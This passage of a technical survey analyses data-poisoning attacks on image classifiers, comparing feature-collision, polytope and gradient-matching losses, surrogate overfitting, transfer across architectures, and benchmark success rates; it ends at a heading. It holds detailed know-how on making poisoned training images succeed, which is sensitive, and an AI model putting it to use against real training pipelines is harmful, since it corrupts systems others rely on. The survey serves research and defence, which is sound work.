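The formula for the last-layer gradient connects gradient matching to the losses that compare features or probabilities. What follows is a derivation from that formula and has not been tested as such. Take a single poison. Its last-layer gradient is $r_ph_p^\top$, the target image's is $r_th_t^\top$, and the length of each is the length of the residual times the length of the feature vector. Dividing the product of the gradients by their lengths gives

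$$\cos(g_t,g_p)=\frac{(r_t\cdot r_p)(h_t\cdot h_p)}{\|r_t\|\|h_t\|\,\|r_p\|\|h_p\|}=\cos(r_t,r_p)\,\cos(h_t,h_p).$$

In the running example, the residual of the plane under the label frog has length 1.24, and that of the unaltered frog has length 0.13. Their cosine is 0.99, so aligning their directions further would gain almost nothing. Suppose the two images' feature vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.30. The table shows what each loss would change if it succeeded completely, with the feature cosine held at 0.30 unless the loss matches features.

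| Frog used as poison | Length of residual | Cosine of residuals | Cosine of features | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.130 | 0.990 | 0.30 | 0.297 |
| Cross-entropy toward frog | 0.013 | 0.990 | 0.30 | 0.297 |
| Cross-entropy toward plane | 1.393 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Soft label matched | 1.239 | 1.000 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Features matched | 1.239 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

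Feature matching raises the direction term. It also restores the length, because equal features produce equal outputs on the surrogate. Soft-label matching mainly restores the length. Cross-entropy toward the poison's own label reduces the length and leaves the direction unchanged. The cosine loss is the same for the first two rows, although the second poison changes the weights only a tenth as much.

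Holding the feature cosine fixed is a simplification, because an optimiser can change the output only by changing the features. Matching the soft label would therefore probably raise the feature cosine somewhat. The cosine between the residuals is high partly because both residuals are negative at frog and positive at the other classes. With this target image, the residual cosine of a frog-labelled poison cannot be lower than 0.54, and it reaches 0.54 only if the network confuses the poison entirely with ships.

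With several poisons, the same algebra leads back to the polytope attacks. If the residuals point in one direction $r$ and have lengths $s_j$ when measured along it, the sum of the last-layer gradients is

$$\sum_j s_j\,r\,h_j^\top=r\,\Big(\sum_j s_jh_j\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

Up to a positive scale factor, the sum in brackets is a weighted average of the poisons' features, as in convex polytope. Here the weights come from the network's errors and are not set directly by the attacker, so the poisons with the largest errors count most. When all the errors are equally large, the average is the plain mean that bullseye polytope matches to the target image's features.

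Yang and colleagues reached part of this result in 2022 with a shorter argument. They argued that in transfer learning the gradient of the new linear layer is proportional to the feature vector, so matching the target image's features also aligns the gradients. The factorisation also shows that the gradients align, provided the residuals point roughly the same way. It gives the gradients' lengths as well, which their argument does not need.

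### Where the factorisation stops

In a fully connected layer before the last, the gradient of a single image is again a product of two vectors, the backpropagated signal and the layer's input, so the cosine between two such gradients also factorises. But the backpropagated signal depends on which units are active in the layers above, so it can differ between two images with equal residuals. Two images with equal final features can also have different inputs to this layer. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position of the image, the gradient is a sum over positions and generally does not factorise.

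Feature collision can therefore align the last layer's gradients perfectly while leaving those of the other layers unaligned. This fits the results of Geiping and colleagues, in which bullseye polytope did almost as well as gradient matching on a six-layer network but almost always failed on ResNet-18. The attacks on the two networks also used different perturbation bounds, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference.

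To save computation, the defence of Yang and colleagues uses the gradient at the input to the last layer to bound how much two images' full gradients can differ. The factorisation shows that this bound, read strictly, can fail. Two frog images with the same output and label have the same gradient at that input, so the bound would make their full gradients equal, but their last-layer gradients differ if their features do. Comparing gradients at that input can still help find unusual images, which is what the defence needs, but it would miss differences of this kind.

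The last layer also cannot explain one of MetaPoison's results. Huang and colleagues altered images of planes but kept the label plane, aiming to make the victim give a new plane any other label. In the last layer, a training step on an image labelled plane raises the plane score of every image whose features have a positive dot product with its own. In the many networks whose features cannot be negative, such a step can never lower any image's plane score. The attack nevertheless succeeded in 95% of trials with planes and in all trials with birds, which used bird poisons. The poisons may have acted through the earlier layers, or the network may not have learned what an ordinary plane looks like, since the 10% poison budget covered all 5,000 training images of the class.

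### Adding the length of the gradient

The cosine loss ignores length, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness. A short gradient barely moves the weights, so a well-aligned poison can still lose to the clean images that push the other way. Correctly labelled images start with short gradients, and nothing in the cosine loss lengthens them. Geiping and colleagues had already noticed that on small, thin networks the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients made a stronger attack than the cosine. Chen and colleagues multiply the two:

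$$D_{\text{mul}}=\|g_p-g_t\|^2\,\big(1-\cos(g_p,g_t)\big),$$

where $g_p$ and $g_t$ are now averages over the poisons and over the available photographs of the target object. They chose a product because the two quantities differ so much in size. The squared distance usually exceeds 10,000 on ResNet-18, while the cosine term never exceeds 2, so in a plain sum the distance would swamp it. In a product, reducing either factor by 1% reduces the loss by 1%. They also tested a sum in which they divided the distance by the length of $g_t$.

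Lengthening the poisons' gradient reduces its Euclidean distance from the target's gradient only up to a point. If the cosine between the gradients is a positive number $c$, the distance is smallest when the poisons' gradient is $c$ times as long as the target's. In the example above, with a cosine of 0.30 and the target's gradient length set to 1, the squared distance is 0.95 at the unaltered frog's gradient length of 0.10. It falls to 0.91 at a length of 0.30 and rises to 1.40 at a length of 1. Minimizing this distance alone would therefore keep a badly aligned gradient short. The product is zero for a perfectly aligned gradient of any length, so it would not correct the length of such a gradient, though bounded poisons are unlikely to achieve perfect alignment.

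Chen and colleagues connect gradient length to their main concern, that a real object never looks exactly the same twice. They compare two sets of poisons whose gradients have the same cosine $c$ to the target gradient $g_t$, but one gradient is longer and closer to $g_t$. They assume that the shorter gradient is less than $c$ times as long as $g_t$, which is the range in which extra length reduces the distance. To first order, after one training step, the longer gradient gives a lower adversarial loss on every image whose own gradient is close enough to $g_t$. If the two poison gradients point in the same direction, "close enough" means within a distance of $c$ times the length of $g_t$. The gradients of other views of the same car are plausibly this close. However, the result covers only one step, and the victim's later steps on clean images can undo part of the effect.

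*Sleeper Agent*, an earlier backdoor attack by Souri, Fowl and colleagues, used gradient length differently, to choose the base images. It aligned the poisons' gradient with the average gradient of images that carry a trigger and the wrong label. Choosing the base images with the longest gradients on the surrogate noticeably improved the attack. *Sleeper Agent* also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while optimising the poisons, a step that Chen and colleagues adopted. Together, the two additions raised the success rate of plain gradient matching by more than 250%, but this figure does not separate the effect of image selection from that of retraining.

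### Targets seen from new angles

Chen and colleagues tested their loss on 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full turn. The attacker had ten views of a car and matched the average of their gradients. The success rate is the share of the remaining views that the victim assigned to the adversarial class. The victims had the same architecture as the surrogate and were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16/255. The last row is for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with five cars, 0.5% of the images poisoned and a bound of 8/255.

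| Victim | Cosine | Euclidean | Normalised sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30.38% | 75.43% | 82.30% | 76.48% |
| VGG11 | 75.15% | 77.30% | 80.18% | 84.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.40% | 87.29% | 88.85% | 90.13% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67.03% | 68.09% | 73.69% | 81.87% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 48.41% | 16.53% | 45.13% | 56.16% |

Averaged over the four CIFAR-10 networks, the product beat the cosine loss by 19.49 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues report as their improvement over the previous best method. More than half of this comes from the small network, where the cosine loss did badly. On the other three, the average gain was 10.6 points. The product beat the Euclidean distance alone by an average of only 6.2 points over the four networks, so most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from taking length into account. The cosine is still needed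 because the Euclidean distance did far worse than the cosine on ImageNet.

Random crops and flips could not replace real views of the target car. When Chen and colleagues applied them to the attacker's photographs under the cosine loss, the success rate on new views fell. They suggest that this happened because the poisons were partly optimized for variations that do not occur when a camera moves around a car.

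To test changes of background and lighting, Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from different viewpoints in two scenes. With the ImageNet subset, the product loss succeeded on 54.92% of the test photographs, compared with 0% without poisoning. The attacker already had ten photographs of each object from each scene, so the result does not show how well the attack would work in a new scene. Chen and colleagues do not report a rate for the cosine loss on these objects, so the result also does not show that the product loss was the better choice.

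In another experiment, the attack targeted a whole species of bird on CIFAR-10 instead of a single image. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species, and the test images showed other individuals. The average success rate over four architectures was 62.2% with the product, 59.2% with the Euclidean distance and 39.8% with the cosine. As with the cars, much of the cosine loss's deficit came from the small network, where the success rate was 14.47%, compared with 50.70% for the product.

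## Overfitting to the surrogate model

An attacker computes each of these losses on surrogate networks, but the victim trains a different network. As optimisation continues, the poisons can come to depend on features that only the surrogates have. The loss on the surrogates then keeps falling while the attack's success on newly trained victim networks stalls or drops. The poison images have overfitted to the sample of networks used to optimise them, much as a network can overfit to its training images.

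Write $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ for the weights of $m$ surrogates and $\ell(X_p;\theta)$ for the attacker's loss on the poisons $X_p$ at the weights $\theta$. The attacker minimises the average on the left but needs the one on the right to be low:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell(X_p;\theta_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim V}\big[\ell(X_p;\theta)\big].$$

Here $V$ is the distribution of networks that the victim's training might produce. The two averages can differ because $m$ is small, or because the surrogates come from a different distribution, for instance because they have a different architecture. Adding surrogates of the same kind helps if $m$ is small, but it cannot correct a wrong distribution.

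An attack can also fail when both averages are low. Most of the failed bullseye polytope attacks failed because of clean images close to the target, and using more surrogates does not remove those images from the victim's training set. A low success rate alone therefore does not show overfitting.

### What differs between surrogate and victim

Changing only the victim model's weights can defeat an attack. In one test with frozen feature extractors, Aghakhani and colleagues made bullseye polytope poisons on a single ResNet-18. The attack succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim had the same weights, 10% when it was a ResNet-18 with other weights, and between 6% and 9% on four other architectures. Success was already so low with new weights that the test could show little further effect from a new architecture.

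When the victim trains from scratch, its starting weights and the order of its images are also random. Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison with 24 surrogates to make six sets of 500 poisoned dog images, with a different random seed for each set. Every set was meant to make victims classify the same bird image as a dog. They trained 300 victims on each set. The distribution of the adversarial loss was almost identical across the six sets and centred near zero, so about half of the victims classified the bird as a dog. Using 24 surrogates had made the seed for the poisons unimportant, but the outcome still depended on chance in the victim's training.

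The surrogate's training images may also differ from the victim's. Zhu and colleagues and later Aghakhani and colleagues pretrained surrogates and victims on sets of CIFAR-10 images that overlapped by half or not at all. With half the images in common, bullseye polytope's success rate was 5.82 percentage points higher than convex polytope's. With none in common, both attacks succeeded in only 20% to 25% of trials, with almost no difference between them. These victims were pretrained on half as many images as those in the main experiments, so the lack of shared images may not explain the whole drop.

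The features also change during training unless the victim freezes the extractor. Huang and colleagues plotted feature vectors from one successful 50-poison attack on a victim trained from scratch. The classes overlapped at the start, and as training separated them, the target image moved from its own class into the poisons' class. The poisons had to act on the network as it changed, but a surrogate stopped at one point in its training represents only that point. A feature match that is perfect there may disappear after a few more training steps.

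### Longer optimisation in MetaPoison

The supplement to MetaPoison directly tests whether longer optimisation hurts the attack. In an experiment that targeted one plane image and poisoned every frog image in CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues saved the poisons at intervals over 200 revisions and trained 20 victim models from scratch on each saved version. They then compared the loss on the 24 surrogates with the loss and success rate on the victims.

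The loss on the surrogates stopped improving after about 25 revisions, but the target's loss on the victims kept falling and the success rate kept rising up to the last revision. This is the reverse of overfitting, and an attacker who watched only the surrogates would have stopped too early. Most of MetaPoison's main experiments used 60 revisions.

The surrogates' curve gives the target's loss after two simulated steps, while the victims' curve gives it after a full training run, so the distance between the curves does not measure overfitting.

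Restarting the surrogates may explain why MetaPoison's poisons did not overfit. Roughly one of the 24 surrogates restarts from new random weights each time the poisons are revised, so 200 revisions use more than 200 sets of starting weights. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single surrogate were ineffective, and that success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24.

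The test used one target image and a large poison budget, and it did not compare architectures. With 20 victim models, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the rise over the whole curve is more reliable than any difference between neighbouring points.

### More surrogates of the same architecture

Chen and colleagues tested whether additional surrogates help across architectures. They used the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which tests each attack in 100 trials with fixed target images. They made all poisons on ResNet-18 and trained the victim models from scratch. The cosine loss comes from *Witches' Brew*, and the product loss multiplies it by the squared distance between the gradients.

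| Loss and surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Cosine, one surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Cosine, four surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Euclidean distance, one surrogate | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Product, one surrogate | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Product, four surrogates | 61% | 57% | 19% |
| Product, one surrogate, retrained | 38% | 27% | 6% |

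The four surrogates share an architecture but have different starting weights. Using four instead of one raised success on ResNet-18 by 10 points for the cosine loss and 9 for the product loss, but lowered it on VGG11 by one point for both. This is what we would expect if extra surrogates make up for a small sample but cannot correct for the wrong architecture. The MobileNet-V2 results fit this explanation less well, because the product loss gained 15 points and the cosine loss gained only one.

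With 100 independent trials, a 10-point difference near 50% could be due to chance. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than this because the attacks share their target images, but every result still depends on the choice of targets. When Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 images of planes, with each of the other nine classes as the adversarial class, the average success rate was 78.94%. Of these attacks, 58.67% succeeded on all eight victims, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

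Changing the loss raised attack success on VGG11 more than adding surrogates did. With one surrogate, the product loss reached 20% on VGG11 and the cosine loss 8%. The Euclidean distance had its best result on VGG11 and a poor one on ResNet-18, the architecture on which the attacker had optimised the poisons, so a loss can do badly on the surrogate's own architecture for reasons other than overfitting. Bullseye polytope is another example, since it failed on every victim in the table. Its success rates are too low to show how much changing the architecture reduces them.

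### The choice of surrogate

In experiments with photographs of cars, Chen and colleagues used the product loss to make poisons on each of four architectures, then tested them on all four. The last column, computed from their figures, averages the success rates on the three architectures other than the surrogate's.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | LeViT | Average on other architectures |
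|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 40.78% | 17.18% | 10.10% | 22.69% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 60.68% | 81.87% | 30.60% | 15.70% | 35.66% |
| VGG11 | 80.17% | 74.42% | 84.44% | 61.09% | 71.89% |
| LeViT | 32.89% | 14.03% | 57.32% | 81.97% | 34.75% |

All four surrogates gave success rates above 80% on their own architecture, so the attacker could not have used those results to tell which poisons would transfer to other architectures. ResNet-18, which many papers use as the surrogate, had the highest success rate on its own architecture and the lowest on the others.

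Poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded on VGG11 in 17.18% of cases, while poisons made on VGG11 succeeded on ResNet-18 in 80.17%. Transfer therefore depends on more than how similar two architectures are, since similarity alone would give about the same rate in both directions. How many networks a perturbation affects seems to depend on the surrogate used to make it. Chen and colleagues point out that VGG11 has no residual modules, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. But it is the only convolutional network in the table without them, so the comparison cannot establish that the shortcuts cause the difference.

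The architectures also differed in their training procedure. ResNet-18 trained at a learning rate ten times that of the other networks, and LeViT trained for 100 epochs instead of 40. Transferring poisons from one architecture to another therefore sometimes changed the training procedure too. The procedure alone cannot explain the results, since poisons from VGG11 worked well on ResNet-18 despite the different learning rate.

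Another proposal is to pick a surrogate that is less accurate than the victim. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu argue that a more accurate victim can extract any feature the surrogate can, so a poison that has the target's features on the surrogate should also have them on the victim. They report success close to 100% even with a surrogate chosen for its lower accuracy. Their argument assumes that more accurate networks learn all the features that less accurate ones do, plus others, which may not be true of networks trained separately.

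The car experiments only partly support this proposal. Without poisoning, ResNet-18 was the most accurate of the three convolutional networks, at 92.15%, and it was the worst surrogate. But VGG11 and MobileNet-V2 were almost equally accurate, at 88.89% and 88.21%, and VGG11's poisons succeeded on other architectures about twice as often as MobileNet-V2's, so something besides accuracy must explain that difference.

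With VGG11 as the surrogate, the choice of loss also affected how much success the attack lost in transfer. Attack success with the cosine loss fell by 24 points, from 75.15% on VGG11 itself to an average of 51.31% on the three other architectures. It fell by 13 points with the product loss, from 84.44% to 71.89%, and by 10 points with the Euclidean distance. Losses that include the gradient's length therefore overfitted less in this test. Matching only the gradient's direction may let the optimiser find a weak signal that is well aligned on the surrogate but easily lost on another network, though no experiment has isolated this explanation.

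### Dropout, several layers and retraining

Training many surrogates takes memory and time. Zhu and colleagues therefore use *dropout* to vary the ones they have. Dropout switches off each unit of a network with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average unchanged, so every optimisation step uses a slightly different network. These variants share one set of trained weights, so they are probably less diverse than separately trained networks.

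One plot shows each attack's own loss on the surrogates and on victim networks that were not used in the optimisation. These are the closest analogue of training and test curves, because both measure the same quantity. On the victims, dropout lowered the minimum loss that feature collision reached and considerably lowered convex polytope's loss. The plot covers only one target image and does not show success rates.

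Dropout also adds noise to the loss. Aghakhani and colleagues found much more of this noise with bullseye polytope than with convex polytope, because bullseye polytope requires the poisons' mean to match the target, and that mean moves whenever dropout changes the network. They averaged the poisons' features over three random draws per step, which raised bullseye polytope's success rate by 8.5 points when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. The same averaging did not help convex polytope. Dropout was active both with and without averaging, so the 8.5-point gain measures the benefit of smoothing the noise.

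Zhu and colleagues note that applying the loss at several depths, which made convex polytope effective under end-to-end training, works somewhat like adding surrogates because it gives the attacker networks of different depths to optimise against. These shallower networks still come from the same architectures, however. In the fine-tuning experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, neither equal weights nor averaging over dropout produced any noticeable transfer to GoogLeNet, though the two together gained about 24 points over convex polytope on three other architectures outside the surrogate set.

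Retraining the surrogate on the current poisons is a way to account for how the victim will respond to them. If the victim would learn to ignore a perturbation, the retrained surrogate should too, and the optimiser has to find another. In the benchmark table, however, retraining lowered the product loss's success rate by 14 or 15 points on all three architectures, including the surrogate's own, so the problem was not just a failure to transfer to other architectures.

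Chen and colleagues found the opposite with photographs of cars and birds. Success rose with the number of retrainings, as Souri and colleagues had found for triggers. Chen and colleagues leave the contradiction for further study. Their car experiments differ from the benchmark in ways that could matter, such as giving the attacker ten views of a car instead of one image and a perturbation bound of 16/255 instead of 8/255. Retraining in Chen and colleagues' algorithm also divides a fixed number of optimisation steps among several versions of the surrogate. With a tight bound, the poisons might not have had enough steps to adapt to each new version, but the experiments do not test this. Computation grows in proportion to the number of retrainings, and on this evidence retraining is not a dependable remedy for overfitting.

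### Random crops and flips

When victims randomly cropped and flipped their training images, the attack of Geiping and colleagues worked far better if the attacker did the same. This could mean that crops and flips make poisons more robust in general, or only that the attacker's procedure should resemble the victim's. Chen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by testing all four combinations of attacker and victim, each with or without crops and flips, on ResNet-18, again with cars as targets.

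| Who uses crops and flips | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and victim | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| Victim only | 38.76% | 66.09% | 62.88% |
| Attacker only | 12.14% | 29.13% | 33.57% |
| Neither | 39.26% | 81.17% | 79.42% |

For every loss, success rates were lowest when the attacker used crops and flips and the victim did not. With the product loss, the rate was 33.57%, compared with 79.42% when neither side used them. The poisons had adapted to a training procedure that the victim did not follow, rather than becoming more robust in general. An attacker can thus overfit to a training procedure as well as to a set of weights, even when the surrogate and victim have the same architecture.

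Other differences in procedure may matter less. In a single trial on all of ImageNet, Chen and colleagues trained the surrogate for 60 epochs and the victim for 120, and the attack succeeded on 99.21% of the car photographs. They conclude that different training settings do not affect the poisons as long as the surrogate has finished learning. The trial supports that conclusion for the number of epochs, but their own results on crops and flips show that it does not hold for training settings in general.

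### Whether cross-entropy overfits more than feature matching

The formulas don't establish whether feature matching overfits less than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy leaves most feature directions free, so the optimiser may settle on a perturbation that works only on the surrogate. Feature matching rules out most of those perturbations, but it compares features in the surrogate's coordinates, so the extra constraints may also be specific to the surrogate.

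Zhu and colleagues give a version of the second argument when they contrast feature collision, which imposes many conditions, with cross-entropy, which depends on a single entry of the output. Their polytope condition is looser than feature collision and transfers better, which supports the view that unnecessary conditions hurt transfer, at least among losses that match features. They did not make any poisons with cross-entropy.

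Published poisoning results show signs of overfitting for both feature-matching and cross-entropy losses. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 10% on new weights, which shows how far feature matching can depend on one extractor. The closest evidence for cross-entropy is that Narcissus's success rate dropped when Zeng and colleagues optimised the trigger for longer on a heavily fine-tuned surrogate. Narcissus is a different kind of attack because it also alters the test image, and the two results measure different things, so they don't show which loss would overfit more under the same conditions.

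Guo and Liu's loss combines the two approaches. They first fine-tune a pretrained network to give the target image the base image's label. They then search for a poison that the fine-tuned network gives that label with near certainty, and whose features on the original network are close to the target's and far from the base image's. The feature terms are meant to ensure that the poison gets its label because it resembles the target, not because it still resembles the base image. Guo and Liu describe their reasoning for the design as intuitive. Determining whether the class term or the feature terms cause more overfitting would require removing each in turn and testing the poisons on new victim models.

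Much of the reasoning about transfer relies on adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made on. Zhu and colleagues cite Tramèr and others, who found that networks trained on the same data share directions in which a small change to an image misleads them. This makes it plausible that one perturbation can move a poison's features toward the target's in several networks.

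The analogy with adversarial examples is incomplete because a poison must also work after the victim trains on it, and the victim can learn to ignore the perturbation. A loss that produces highly transferable adversarial examples could therefore produce weak poisons. Testing this requires an experiment that uses the same surrogates, perturbation bound and target images for both losses, and that trains new victims at several points of the optimisation, as Huang and colleagues did for MetaPoison.

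## What success rates show when attacks are compared under common conditions

Most of the success rates so far come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Each paper used its own networks, training recipe, pixel bound and number of trials, so a higher rate in one paper than in another is weak evidence that its loss is better. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt several attacks in a common framework and measured how much these choices matter. They point out that comparisons within a single paper could also be unequal. For example, Zhu and colleagues gave convex polytope a fixed pixel bound but compared it with a version of feature collision that only penalized large changes.

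### Re-creating the original experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated the original experiments as closely as they could, with 100 trials each. They drew the target image, the base images and one of ten pretrained networks at random for each trial. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, using 50 poisons against a fine-tuned variant of the small network AlexNet. Convex polytope succeeded in 88%, using five poisons against a ResNet-18 with a new last layer. They then changed one condition at a time.

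| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Adam, with normalised pixels, crops and flips | 42% | 37% |
| SGD, with normalised pixels, crops and flips | 51% | 12% or 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (unchanged set-up) |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pretrained on other classes (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
| Victim of a different architecture from the surrogate | 4% | 16% |
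| Target image mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% |

The networks in both original papers were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum is more common for image networks. When the victim used SGD with crops and flips, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51%, and that of convex polytope fell to 19% according to the main text, or 12% according to the appendix. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but the table supports this only for convex polytope, because feature collision did no better with Adam than with SGD once the victim used crops and flips.

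The pixel bound had the opposite pattern, lowering the success rate of convex polytope by 8 points and that of feature collision by 85. One likely reason is that the original feature collision attack blends the target image into each poison at 30% opacity. Blending changes each pixel by 30% of the difference between the two images, so it exceeds a bound of 8/255 wherever they differ by more than about 27/255. The bound therefore removes most of the blending, and the attack had already failed without blending in experiments by Shafahi and colleagues.

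The convex polytope attack did even better when the victim's extractor came from a different dataset, reaching 100% success with the original bound of 25.5/255. A later test also took the extractor from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, but used a bound of 8/255 and a standard training recipe, with five poisons among 500 images. The attack succeeded in 19% of those trials.

Dataset size also changed which attack succeeded more often, even with the poison budget fixed at 1%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues went from 5 poisons among 500 images to 500 among the 50,000 in the full CIFAR-10 training set, the success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%.

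Their evidence that the choice of classes matters is weaker. They write that success changes dramatically when the classes are random, but feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair, plane and frog, and in 92% on random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded in 83% of trials on its original pair and 88% on random pairs, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither attack's original pair was unusually easy.

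### A shared benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all attacks with the same randomly chosen target and base images, a perturbation bound of 8/255, and a victim that trains with SGD and augments its data with crops and flips. In the transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The white-box attacker has access to the victim's extractor. The black-box attacker makes poisons on ResNet-18 for victims that use VGG11 or MobileNet-V2. When victims train from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, and the success rate is an average over all three architectures.

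They ran a similar set of tests on Tiny ImageNet, with 250 poisons and VGG16 as the attacker's network.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, white-box transfer | Tiny ImageNet, black-box transfer | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
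| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for the first two attacks, 16% and 24% with a white-box attacker, with no explanation for the difference. On either set of figures, bullseye polytope is far ahead when the attacker knows the extractor. Its lead over convex polytope was only about 5 points in the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, which used a looser bound and victims whose weights the attacker did not have. In the benchmark's black-box tests, the lead almost disappears. Equal weights therefore seem to help most when the surrogate's features match the victim's exactly and the bound is tight, although the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

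Neither feature collision nor convex polytope is consistently better. Convex polytope succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 but much less often on Tiny ImageNet. The ranking also depends on the number of poisons. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test with 250 poisons, equal to the number of images in one class, white-box feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials and convex polytope in 49%. When the attacker used several architectures as surrogates, the black-box rates at this budget were 69% and 37%. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the gains from a larger budget as almost always small, but feature collision's white-box rate quadrupled with the increase.

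Gradient matching had an average success rate of 26% across three architectures. Its rate was 45% on ResNet-18, the surrogate's architecture, and much lower on the other two. On MobileNet-V2 the rate was 25%, compared with the 36% that Chen and colleagues measured in the same benchmark. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the 11-point difference could be due to chance.

Bullseye polytope's 44% success rate on Tiny ImageNet is harder to reconcile with its failure on CIFAR-10, since the victims were trained from scratch in both cases. The share of the class that the attacker controls may explain part of the difference. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so 250 poisons make up half of the adversarial class, while 500 poisons make up only a tenth of the class on CIFAR-10. As a share of the whole training set, though, the poisons are fewer on Tiny ImageNet (0.25%) than on CIFAR-10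 (1%). The networks also differ. The VGG16 used on Tiny ImageNet has no residual shortcuts and classified only 59% of clean images correctly, so a typical target image was less firmly classified even before poisoning.

Half of a class is a lot for an attacker to control. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the most frequent source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled one such site could poison about a tenth of a class, which is the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests. With 1,000 classes of equal size, a tenth of one class is 0.01% of the data, much less than most papers assume.

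### Rates measured in 2026 and their precision

Han and colleagues ran three attacks from this benchmark at three perturbation bounds, before applying any defence. They used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 victim, and 20 trials per setting, each with a different pair of base and target. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals calculated from the number of successes.

| Loss | Victim's training | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 | Bound 22/255 |
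|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Transfer learning | 15% (5–36) | 25% (11–47) | 35% (18–57) |
| Bullseye polytope | Transfer learning | 100% (84–100) | 100% (84–100) | 95% (76–99) |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 75% (53–89) | 95% (76–99) | 100% (84–100) |

The intervals follow a formula due to the statistician Edwin Wilson. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $N$ independent trials and $z=1.96$, the ends of the interval are

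$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

The more familiar standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, is zero when every trial succeeds, so an attack that succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials would appear certain to succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this by setting $\hat p$ to one half in the standard error whenever there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, an exception the Wilson interval doesn't require.

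Feature collision and bullseye polytope were tested against the same kind of victim, and the intervals for bullseye polytope are far higher at every bound. Bullseye polytope also did better in the benchmark's white-box tests, so its advantage with a known extractor is well supported. Gradient matching can't be ranked with these two because its attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure but not the weights, and had to influence every layer. A 75% success rate in that setting may be a greater achievement than 100% in transfer learning, but the table doesn't show whether it is, because Han and colleagues did not run the losses under each other's conditions.

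Feature collision's 15% success rate is close to the 18% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured when they enlarged their transfer benchmark to 500 poisons and 50,000 images. Gradient matching's 75% is 30 points higher than the 45% they measured for the same architecture, bound and budget. That difference is almost three times its standard error of 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two studies drew different targets and may also have run the attack differently.

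The effect of the bound is less clear than it looks from the rows. Feature collision rose from 3 successes to 7, but this could have happened even if the bound had no effect. Gradient matching failed five times at 8/255 and never at 22/255. If the bound made no difference and the trials were independent, the chance of all five failures falling among the trials with the tighter bound would be about 2%. Test accuracy stayed between 94.55% and 94.91% in all nine settings, so a victim who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed even the attacks that always succeeded.

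On Tiny ImageNet, Han and colleagues ran bullseye polytope against a VGG-16 trained from scratch, and the attack succeeded in 6 of 20 trials (30%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 52%, which includes the benchmark's 44%. The result supports the earlier finding that feature matching sometimes works against a victim trained from scratch.

Detecting small differences between losses requires many more trials than these papers ran. A researcher needs about 390 independent trials per loss to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 45% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 35% and 65%, about 40 are enough. Giving every loss the same target images, as the benchmark does, reduces the number of trials needed if the losses tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

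### Easy and hard target images

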